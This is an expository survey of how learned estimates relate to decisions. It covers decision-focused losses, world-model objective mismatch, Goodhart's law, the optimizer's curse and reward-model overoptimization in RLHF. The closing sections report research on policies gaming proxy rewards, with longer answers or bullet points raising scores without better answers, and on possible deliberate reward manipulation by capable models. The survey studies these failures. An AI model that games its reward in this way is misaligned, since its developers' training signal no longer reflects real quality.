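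Suppose the decision gradient is (0, 1) and the prediction gradient is (60, −80), which has length 100. Their sum is (60, −79), so a training step that follows it increases the decision loss. Jeon and colleagues first scale both gradients to length 1, which gives (0, 1) and (0.6, −0.8), and then add them to get (0.6, 0.2). This direction is halfway between the two, so a small enough step along it reduces both losses. They then scale the combined gradient so that its length is the geometric mean of the original lengths, which is 10 here. In another version, the weight of the prediction gradient fades after about 50 rounds of training.

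They tested the method with small neural networks, running each experiment ten times. The table shows regret on a scale from 0 for the best decision to 1 for a very bad one. The weighted average is the best of five weights, chosen afterwards:

| Task | Prediction loss only | Decision loss only | Weighted average of losses | Halfway direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, equal weights | 0.258 | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.066 |
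| Knapsack, different weights | 0.360 | 0.330 | 0.219 | 0.201 |
| Advertising budget | 0.425 | 0.163 | 0.168 | 0.102 |
| Advertising budget with 500 irrelevant targets | 0.577 | 0.387 | 0.338 | 0.278 |
| Portfolio | 0.515 | 0.517 | 0.509 | 0.504 |

On the advertising tasks, decision training clearly beat prediction training, and the halfway direction did better than either. The irrelevant targets are random numbers that the network also has to predict, so they use up capacity in a network with only ten hidden units. On the portfolio task, all the methods did about equally well.

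The main practical advantage over a weighted average is that the user doesn't have to find the right weight. The best weight on the decision loss was 0.01 for portfolios, but 0.9 or 0.99 for the advertising tasks. The results varied a lot between runs, so small differences between the combined methods are not reliable. On the first knapsack task, for example, the reported error for prediction training was 0.318, larger than its average regret.

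### Choosing a solver for the travelling-salesman problem

Another way to combine objectives is to add a ranking loss to a regression loss. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a simple decision in *Graph Neural Network-based Algorithm Selection for the Traveling Salesman Problem*. Given a set of cities, a network predicts the length of the tour that each of five solvers would find within a time limit, and a program runs the solver with the shortest predicted tour. They trained the network with each of 14 losses on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others.

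A useful measure is how much of the possible improvement a network achieves. At 0%, it does no better than always using the single best solver, and at 100% it picks the best solver every time. These percentages follow from the average costs that Li and colleagues report:

| Training loss | 10-second limit | 60-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error + LambdaRank | 73% | −59% |
| Huber loss + ListNet | 10% | 66% |
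| MSE | 55% | 53% |
| ListNet | 48% | 56% |
| RankNet | 13% | 11% |

LambdaRank, ListNet and RankNet are ranking losses, and the Huber loss is a version of squared error that is less sensitive to large errors. A different combination won at each time limit, and the winner at 10 seconds was the worst of all 14 losses at 60. MSE came second at 10 seconds and fifth at 60. Li and colleagues picked the winners by their results on the test problems, so the winning scores look better than they would on new problems. The 60-second results also depend on very few problems, because the single best solver already matched the best available result on 289 of the 300.

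The way the researchers prepared the data helped MSE here. For each problem, they subtracted the average cost of the five solvers and divided by the spread. Subtracting the average removes the part of the cost that all five options share, which cannot affect the choice. PEAR filters out the same kind of error during training, but here changing the regression targets was enough.

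## Does a more accurate world model make a better planner?

A route planner knows which roads lead where, and a puzzle solver knows what each move does. A robot often has to learn this too. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, the estimator is a *world model*, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. A typical system repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts and records each state, the action it took and the state that followed.
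2. Training fits the model to these records.
3. A planner simulates many action sequences from the current state by feeding each predicted state back into the model. Each simulation is called a *rollout*.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the sequence with the highest predicted reward, observes the real result and plans again.

Some systems use the simulations to train a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state, instead of planning at every step.

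Training usually maximises the model's *likelihood*, the probability it assigns to the observed next states. If the model predicts a normal distribution with a fixed spread, this is the same as minimising the MSE. But the robot's performance depends on the reward it collects. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) called this problem *objective mismatch* in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. A system optimises one objective in the hope of improving a second, which is often uncorrelated with the first.

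### What accuracy guarantees

As with linear costs, a small enough error does guarantee something. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the difference between a policy's total reward in the model and in reality:

difference ≤ √2 γR/(1 − γ)² × (√ε + 2√δ)

Here R is the largest possible reward per step, and γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The model's average error on the training data is at most ε, and the policy differs from the one that collected the data by at most δ. Both are measured as Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another.

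The bound is very loose. If γ is 0.99 and rewards are between 0 and 1, the total reward is at most 100, but the factor in front is about 14,000. The bound is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 0.00005, even for the policy that collected the data. A new policy adds the second term, which improving the model cannot reduce.

### Likelihood and reward in two simulated tasks

Lambert and colleagues measured the relationship on cartpole, where a cart balances a pole, and half cheetah, where a simulated two-legged body runs. They trained 1,000 models for the first task and 2,400 for the second, and averaged the reward over ten trials per model. These are Lambert and colleagues' correlations between likelihood and reward:

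| Data used to measure likelihood | Cartpole | Half cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Expert runs | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Runs collected during learning | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole state space | −0.06 | 0.19 |

Planning with more accurate models tended to produce higher reward in most of these comparisons, but the relationship was weak. On cartpole, it disappeared when the data covered states far from those visited in any good run.

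A low correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In one cartpole experiment, the reward reached its maximum of 180 well before the likelihood stopped improving, so later gains in accuracy could not raise it. The low correlation for half cheetah on expert runs is also hard to interpret, because some early trials ended in a failure from which the body could not recover.

The researchers then searched for a model with a high likelihood but a low reward. They took a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and changed only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This proves that such models exist, but ordinary training does not search for them.

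One proposed remedy gives more weight to transitions close to the best trajectory, with the weight falling exponentially with distance. On cartpole, this helped when the training set was small but made results more variable when it was large. Training only on points very close to the trajectory also hurt, because the model had no information about what happens after a small deviation. The main limitation is that the method requires knowing the best trajectory in advance, which reduces the need for a planner.

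### How one-step errors grow

The likelihood usually measures predictions one step ahead, but a rollout uses each prediction as the input for the next one. Suppose a model's predicted position is 1 cm too high at every step. The one-step squared error is 1 cm², but the error after 50 steps depends on how the system treats an existing deviation:

| Effect of each step on an existing deviation | Error after 50 steps |
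|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% | 10 cm |
| Leaves it unchanged | 50 cm |
| Enlarges it by 10% | 11.6 m |

A balanced pole is a system of the third kind, at least while the deviation is small. Replanning limits the damage because each new plan starts from the real state, but the planner still chooses the first action using states predicted many steps ahead. Wei and colleagues list several remedies, such as training the model on multi-step predictions. Lambert and colleagues found that likelihood correlated slightly better with reward when they measured it on whole stretches of a trajectory instead of shuffled transitions.

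### Where the planner goes

A model can also be accurate on its training data but wrong in the states where the planner uses it. Lambert and colleagues trained cartpole models on data from a task where the cart had to stay near position 0. When they used the planner to move the cart to other positions, performance fell as the target got farther from 0, because the training data contained few states that far away.

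Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mismatched No More* that a very accurate model can produce a bad policy if the policy steers toward the few states where the model is wrong. A poor model can produce a good policy if its errors are in states the policy never visits.

Their method adds a penalty to the reward for transitions that are more likely in the model than in reality. If the model gives a transition a probability of 0.5 and the true probability is 0.05, the penalty is ln 10, or about 2.3. The true probabilities are unknown, so a classifier trained to tell real transitions from simulated ones estimates the ratio of the two probabilities. Training adjusts both the model and the policy to increase the same quantity, a lower bound on the logarithm of the policy's true expected reward.

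The model that maximises this quantity is inaccurate by design. If two trajectories are equally likely in reality but earn rewards of 1 and 3, the best model gives them probabilities of 25% and 75%. The penalty keeps the guarantee valid despite this bias towards high rewards, though the guarantee also requires a perfect classifier. A practical version that departs from the theory matched earlier model-based methods and did better on some tasks where rewards are hard to find.

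### Fitting only what changes values

A model trained to predict everything also uses capacity on details that no decision depends on, such as moving shadows in a camera image. Extra data can make a system learn its task more slowly, as happened when Lambert and colleagues added thousands of irrelevant transitions to the cartpole data.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) proposes fitting a model only to what affects values. A planner often evaluates a state by a *Bellman update*, the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same Bellman updates for every policy and value function in those sets.

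Suppose an action leads equally often to two rooms, one with a value of 4 and the other with a value of 8. A model that always predicts a third room, with a value of 6, is wrong about every transition. But the average value of the next state is 6 in both cases, so the planner loses nothing by using the wrong model. The wrong model is also simpler, because it predicts a single outcome.

The model can lead to bad decisions when the task changes. If the three rooms are now worth 10, 0 and 6, the true average is 5, but the model still gives 6, so the planner would prefer this action to a better one worth 5.5.

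Each additional policy or value function leaves fewer equivalent models. With 10 states and 4 actions, a table of transition probabilities has 360 free numbers. By Grimm and colleagues' formula, matching the updates for 4 independent policies and 5 independent value functions leaves at most 200 of them free. With 10 independent value functions instead of 5, only the true model remains. A model that works for every task and every policy must therefore be accurate.

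Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the model class contains one. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models trained for value equivalence can outperform conventional models of the same capacity. Training for value equivalence is another way to train on decision quality, and its advantage again depends on the model being too limited to fit everything.

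The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, which *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes. It plans with an abstract model that does not have to reproduce the real states. However, *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that this model generally could not evaluate policies accurately, especially ones unlike those that had collected its data. This limited how much planning could improve on what MuZero had already learned. MuZero's search also uses a learned policy to choose which actions to explore, which keeps it where the model is more accurate. The paper suggests that MuZero's success may come less from planning than from the better representation of values and policies that the model provides.

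### Equal error, different success

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) directly tests whether the location of the error matters when its total size stays the same. An agent on an 8 × 8 grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter for the task: the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent has the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a flag that switches at every step and two moving distractors.

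The researchers did not train the 48 main models. They took the true simulator and added random noise to its predictions, with eight noise levels for the relevant numbers and six for the irrelevant ones. The planner simulates all 256 sequences of four moves and looks up the exact value of each final state. The lookup rounds positions to the nearest cell and ignores the irrelevant numbers. Each model controlled the agent for 300 episodes. Four of them illustrate the result:

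| Noise on relevant numbers | Noise on irrelevant numbers | Total squared error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 97% |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.151 | 97% |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.152 | 37% |
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.864 | 97% |

The second and third models differ by less than 1% in total error, but their success rates differ by 60 percentage points. The fourth has twelve times the error of the third but succeeds far more often. Even the first has some error, because the distractors move at random. Across the 48 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.32 with total error and −0.98 with error on the relevant numbers.

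The design guarantees part of this result. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, noise on the irrelevant numbers can't change the planner's choices, because the planner never reads them. The experiment shows that total error can be a very poor guide to success, but it can't show how often trained models have such lopsided errors.

Success stayed at 97% until the noise on the relevant numbers reached 0.10 of a cell, then fell to 85% at 0.20 and 46% at 0.30. Rounding absorbs small errors, so reducing the relevant error may not help either. The researchers also compared two models, one with noise on the colour and the other with noise on the switching flag. Both succeeded 97% of the time on the original task. When the colour determined which of two goals was safe, the success rate of the model with noise on the colour fell to 82%, although its total error was smaller.

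### Do learned errors look like this?

Wang and colleagues state that they did not intend the added noise to imitate trained models. They also trained seven kinds of neural network on the same grid, and here their measure of relevant error failed too. These are five of the seven:

| Training | Total error | Relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 transitions, equal weights | 0.145 | 0.076 | 75% |
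| Same, extra weight on key pickups and door openings | 0.128 | 0.043 | 79% |
| Same, extra weight on relevant numbers | 0.111 | 0.020 | 35% |
| Same, relevant numbers only | 0.102 | 0.011 | 4% |
| 12,000 transitions, equal weights | 0.355 | 0.383 | 70% |

The network with the lowest relevant error was the worst planner. According to the paper, this was because its rollouts drifted into states unlike its training data. Ignoring irrelevant details is therefore risky when the model has to use its own output as input. Across all seven kinds, higher error went with slightly *higher* success on both measures, although seven is too few for a reliable correlation.

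Unlike the added noise, learned errors can be systematic, so they don't average out over many rollouts, and they can be concentrated in rare events. A separate network was trained on 12,000 random transitions, few of which were key pickups. When the agent reached the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for "has the key", below the 0.5 needed to open the door. This blocked every simulated path to the goal, and the agent never succeeded, although the average error on each predicted value was small.

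The researchers partly addressed the first difference by making the added noise persist from step to step. The noise was still harmful only on relevant numbers, and more persistence did not always increase the harm. The 60-point gap is therefore good evidence of what can happen, but the learned networks are better evidence of what training produces.

### An error shared by all actions

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) studied only trained models in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. These are *latent* world models, which turn each camera image into a vector and predict the next vector instead of the next image. The planner prefers actions whose predicted vector is close to the goal image's vector.

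In such models, a low prediction error can be meaningless, because the network can achieve it by giving almost every image the same vector. The vectors then no longer distinguish good outcomes from bad ones. Without its safeguard against this, one model's prediction error fell by a factor of about ten thousand, but its success rate also fell on every task.

For healthy models, Min and colleagues ran 300 action sequences from the same simulator state and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. As in the two-route example, they split the error into a shift shared by all 300 predictions and an error in the differences between outcomes.

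Shifting both predicted positions by the same amount can change which action the planner picks, unlike adding a constant to two travel times. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and two actions lead to (1, 0) and (2, 0). A shift of (0, 5) moves both predictions away from the goal but keeps the first one closer. A shift of (−2, 0) puts the second prediction on the goal, so the planner wrongly picks the second action.

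The researchers used the real outcomes to correct one part of the prediction error at a time, either the shift shared by all actions or the differences between actions. They tested four kinds of model on four tasks, with 256 new starting states per task. The shared shift was the larger part of the error in 14 of the 16 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting the differences led to a better ranking of the actions and a better top 30, even though it left more error. In an earlier sample for one of the six, correcting the shift removed 92% of the squared error and gave a rank correlation of 0.64 with the true outcomes, while correcting the differences removed 8% and gave 0.84.

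This is stronger evidence than the noise experiment, because the errors came from training. But correcting the differences uses 300 vectors of information, while correcting the shift uses only one. Both corrections also require the real outcomes, which a planner doesn't have, so they show which errors matter but not that training can fix them. In a separate study of another model, correcting the shift worked better on two tasks.

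### A prediction that did not hold up

Min and colleagues also tested whether a different training loss would improve decisions. A known weakness of squared error is that a model that is unsure how the outcomes of different actions differ can lower its error by predicting smaller differences. With a cosine of 0.3 between the predicted and true differences, full-sized predictions have a relative squared error of 1.40. Shrinking them to 30% of the true size lowers the error to 0.91 but doesn't improve their direction.

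An exploratory analysis suggested that models trained to avoid this shrinkage had higher errors but made better choices. The researchers therefore preregistered a replication, fixing four predictions before collecting the data. The task was to push a T-shaped block to a target. They compared nine models trained with squared-error losses and nine trained with losses that discourage shrinkage, using 2,048 new starting states with four action sequences each. They computed regret from how far the block ended up from its target position and angle.

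| Steps ahead | Prediction for the models that avoid shrinkage | Measured difference | Adjusted interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | higher error in the differences | +0.044 | 0.033 to 0.056 |
| 20 | lower regret | −0.064 | −0.127 to 0.001 |
| 5 | higher error in the differences | −0.022 | −0.029 to −0.015 |
| 5 | lower regret | −0.025 | −0.059 to 0.008 |

Only the first prediction held up. The third came out the opposite way, and neither difference in regret was clearly distinguishable from zero. The study therefore did not confirm that the models with higher error make better decisions, but it did not rule this out either, because the difference in regret at 20 steps only just missed the threshold. An interval for that comparison alone would probably have excluded zero, but the researchers had committed to a stricter test that accounted for all four comparisons. The study also tested only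 one task, with choices among only four sequences.

Tests with the full planner were also inconclusive, and none of the new losses clearly improved the success rate over squared error with the same amount of training. On a task with a jointed arm, for example, one new loss reduced the error in the differences by 8.4% at five steps, while the success rate changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5.

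The clearest change in success came from the additional training with squared error. On the block-pushing task, this training reduced the error in the differences, mostly by shrinking them, but success fell from 89.1% to 82.4%. The interval for this drop is 1.4 to 12.0 points. The additional training also used new data, so the shrinkage may not have caused the drop.

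## Is this gap a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original version, in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, was that a pattern in statistical data tends to break down once policymakers try to use it for control. For example, exam results normally reflect what students know, but a school under pressure to raise them may teach exam technique instead of the subject.

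Some failures of learned estimates fit Goodhart's law. The estimate is accurate on ordinary data, but an optimiser looking for the option with the best estimate finds one where the estimate is wrong. Other failures happen without this loss of accuracy.

### Four variants

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimisation. They distinguish four variants, which often occur together.

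In *regressional Goodhart*, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for the proxy also selects for the error. This happens in greedy best-first search. Suppose the open list holds 100 states that are all 10 steps from the goal, and the heuristic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1. The search picks the state with the lowest h, which averages about 7.5.

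In *extremal Goodhart*, optimisation leads to a region where the proxy and the goal are related differently. This can happen because a simple formula fits well only in the range people have observed, or because the underlying process changes. For example, wind speed varies with height differently above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air closest to the ground. The 2,047 useless states are another example, because the heuristic was exact on the training plans but wrong in the tree. World models have the same problem when a planner steers into unfamiliar states. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate.

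In *causal Goodhart*, an action changes the proxy without having the expected effect on the goal. For example, a teacher can raise test scores by altering them, but the students learn nothing more. Sokoban has a partial parallel, since pushing a box into a corner beside its target brings the box nearer to the target but makes the puzzle unsolvable. This move is also a case of extremal Goodhart, because the training plans contain no stuck boxes.

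*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story of a colonial government in India that paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. An ordinary graph search has no goals that conflict with the user's, so this variant does not apply to it.

Several of the failures in earlier sections fit none of the four. A heuristic equal to h* is perfectly accurate even when it leaves many states tied. When a seller orders the mean demand, the forecast is correct, but the decision requires a different number. When GBFS uses exact costs-to-go, it can still return a high-cost path because it ignores the cost of reaching each state.

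### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed the regressional case for decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the highest. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option is usually too high. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Call the chosen option i and the truly best option b:

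1. The disappointment is the estimate for i minus the true value of i.
2. The true value of b is at least that of i, so the disappointment is at least the estimate for i minus the true value of b.
3. The estimate for i is the highest, so the disappointment is also at least the estimate for b minus the true value of b.
4. Which option is b does not depend on the estimates, so this last difference averages zero. The average disappointment is therefore zero or more.

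Suppose ten options all have a true value of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and variance 1. Each estimate has a 0.933 probability of being below 1.5, so the probability that all ten are below 1.5 is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half. The highest estimate therefore exceeds 1.5 about half the time, and it averages 1.54. The average is 0.56 with two options and 0.85 with three.

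The decision-maker expects 1.54 and gets 0, but the regret is also 0 because no other option was better. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) also distinguishes the curse, which is an over-optimistic estimate, from a bad decision.

The two quantities can even move in opposite directions. Suppose three options have true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with normal errors of variance 1:

| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Average disappointment | Average regret |
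|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The disappointment figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007), because a simulation error had made most of the original paper's figures too low. Disappointment falls steadily as the options differ more in value. Regret starts at zero, because any choice between equal options is as good as another, then rises, and falls again once the options differ so much that mistakes are rare.

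Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior expectation, which pulls noisy estimates towards the average. If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy estimates, this corrects the disappointment but doesn't change the choice. It can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose true values vary around 0 with a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4 shrinks to 3 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.6, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, so the option that looked worse is now the better choice. For a learned heuristic, it is hard to know how noisy its value is for an unfamiliar state. Ben-Haim raises the same objection in general, asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from.

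In graph search, the curse mostly causes extra work. The search adds up the true edge costs along a path, so the cost it reports for the path it returns is accurate. But states whose estimated costs are too low keep reaching the front of the open list, and the search expands them even though they don't lead to good paths.

The curse can also enter through training, because a Bellman target takes the minimum over a state's successors. Suppose ten successors are each 5 steps from the goal and their values have independent standard normal errors. The lowest value then averages 3.46. Adding the one step to reach a successor gives an average target of 4.46 instead of 6, and later targets can inherit the error. An error shared by all ten successors would not cause this bias, because it would not affect which value is lowest.

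### When more options make the result worse

With normal errors, adding options still improves the true value of the one selected, but by less than it would if the estimates were exact. Rare large errors can be much worse. In this example, true values are normal with a variance of 1, and an optimiser picks the option with the highest estimate. The normal errors also have a variance of 1, while the rare errors add 30 to one estimate in a thousand and leave the others exact.

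| Options compared | True value, exact estimates | True value, normal errors | True value, rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 |

The rare errors have a mean squared error of 0.9, slightly lower than the 1.0 of the normal errors, and they do less harm than the normal errors when there are 10 or 100 options. But with 1,000 options, there is a 63% chance of at least one large error. When one occurs, the optimiser picks an option whose true value may be no better than average, and searching only 100 options would have given a better result.

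*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how likely very large errors are (the tail of the error's distribution). It calls the law weak if over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. The table is based on the assumption that an error is independent of the option's true value. *The Strong, weak and benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi) proposes a formal version of the law without that assumption.

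### Learned rewards

Optimisation pressure is strongest when the estimate is a learned reward. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score answers. A developer then trains the language model, here called the policy, to write answers that get high scores.

The reward model is not usually the product of regression. According to Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, the standard training loss for a pair of answers is

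log(1 + e^(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

where r is the reward model's score. This is the logistic loss that Chrestien and colleagues use to rank states. Squared error therefore cannot be the cause of what goes wrong with these models, and a ranking loss does not prevent it.

A developer can optimize for the scores to different degrees. In *best-of-N sampling*, the policy writes N answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score, which leaves the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the policy over many updates, so it can start to produce answers unlike any that people compared.

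*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example of causal Goodhart. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training the policy on those scores then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, adversarial effects were unlikely in its experiments because its models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and its results might not hold for more capable models.

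### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on random errors or unfamiliar states. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. The total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The possible frequencies form a region with flat sides, so finding the best policy is a linear optimization problem, like choosing a route.

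Suppose a repair crew works at most six hours a day. A hard repair takes two hours and an easy repair takes one. The true reward is the number of hard repairs, but the proxy counts all repairs equally. The crew starts out averaging half a repair of each kind per day, and always changes the two averages in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

| Stage | Hard repairs | Easy repairs | Proxy reward | True reward |
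|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The day is full | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Highest proxy reward | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

While the crew has spare time, it adds repairs of both kinds, so both rewards rise. Once the day is full, the crew can raise the count only by replacing one hard repair with two easy ones, which lowers the true reward. If an easy repair were worth more than half as much as a hard one, this replacement would raise both rewards.

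In general, if the angle between the two reward vectors is less than 90° and training starts inside the region, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a side of the region, it has to turn, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A fall is less likely when the angle is small.

Karwowski and colleagues turn this into a rule for stopping early. The user supplies an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. In the example, the proxy vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, and setting θ to the true angle of 45° gives a threshold of 1. The gain per unit of distance is 1.41 before the day is full and 0.45 afterwards, so the crew stops at two repairs of each kind.

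Stopping early prevents the fall in true reward but may miss some reward. The best plan has three hard repairs, and the crew never reaches it by following the proxy. If an easy repair were really worth 0.6, continuing would have raised the true reward from 3.2 to 3.6, but a user who knew only that the angle was at most 45° would still have stopped.

The researchers tested the theory on small simulated problems, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in practice, but it shows that an imperfect proxy often causes no fall. Early stopping prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of problem. If the user's bound on the angle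 is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

According to Karwowski and colleagues, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found the same rise and fall in language models, with a milder fall for larger reward models and more training data.

### A perfect ranking can train a policy slowly

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that even perfect accuracy does not guarantee useful training. The reward model must also give clearly different scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. They measure this spread by the *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers.

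In a simple policy where each answer has its own adjustable weight, training changes that weight at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose the policy writes a good answer and a bad one, each about half the time. If one reward model scores them 1 and 0, the good answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the rate is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, fifty times slower, although both models rank the answers correctly. Putting the two models on the same overall scale may not help, because most of one model's range may cover answers the policy almost never writes.

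For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. For the simple kind of policy, the paper also proves that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one can produce it quickly. The inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly.

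At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train the policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem does not mean that accurate reward models are bad. In best-of-N sampling, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, because the method only requires identifying the best answer.

To test the theory, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards. Another reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They also built one artificially, by squeezing the true reward's scores together without changing their order. All the rewards were on a common scale. These are four of the seven:

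| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned only from the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed reward, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of models. An average of variance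 and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

The reward's accuracy mattered more in longer training. The true reward levelled off sooner with the learned rewards and could then fall. That fall is a Goodhart effect. The slow start is a different problem, because the squeezed reward ranks every pair correctly and stopping early would make the result worse.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

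Malik and colleagues compared reward models on a larger scale. In most of their benchmark, RewardBench 2, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. They also used 113 reward models for best-of-16 sampling on other tasks, and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained the same policy with 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lines of models, even if the reward model had one of the top scores. Results also dropped when the reward model had been trained on a different set of prompts from the policy.

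For each reward model, Malik and colleagues reported the best policy saved at any point in training, over a range of settings. This is a reasonable way to measure what a reward model can achieve, but it works like early stopping with access to the real results, so it can hide differences in how badly a policy deteriorates later.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy with two reward models that write an explanation before choosing between two answers. The accuracies of the two models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tasks, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

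The researchers then checked how often the reward model made the correct choice for the wrong reason. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. The model correctly scores the sympathetic answer higher, but it does so because that answer has bullet points.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Correct choices with wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B | Correct choices with wrong reasons, RRM-32B |
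|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

This looks like causal Goodhart. Bullet points may accompany good answers in the comparisons, but a policy can add them without improving the answer. Two reward models are too few to show that wrong reasons caused the collapse, since the models also differ in other ways. The check also relied on another model, Gemini-3-Pro, to write the reference explanations and judge whether the reasons matched them. The researchers' training method provides stronger evidence. It rewards a correct choice only if the explanation also matches the reference, which reduced the share of wrong reasons and led to better policies than training on the choices alone.

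*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors in a reward can help. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer 50% of the time, a mediocre one 45% and an excellent one 5%, and their true rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.32. By the formula above, the mediocre answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.126, and the excellent answer's at 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward falls to 0.05. The mediocre answer's weight then shrinks, and the excellent answer's grows faster, at 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

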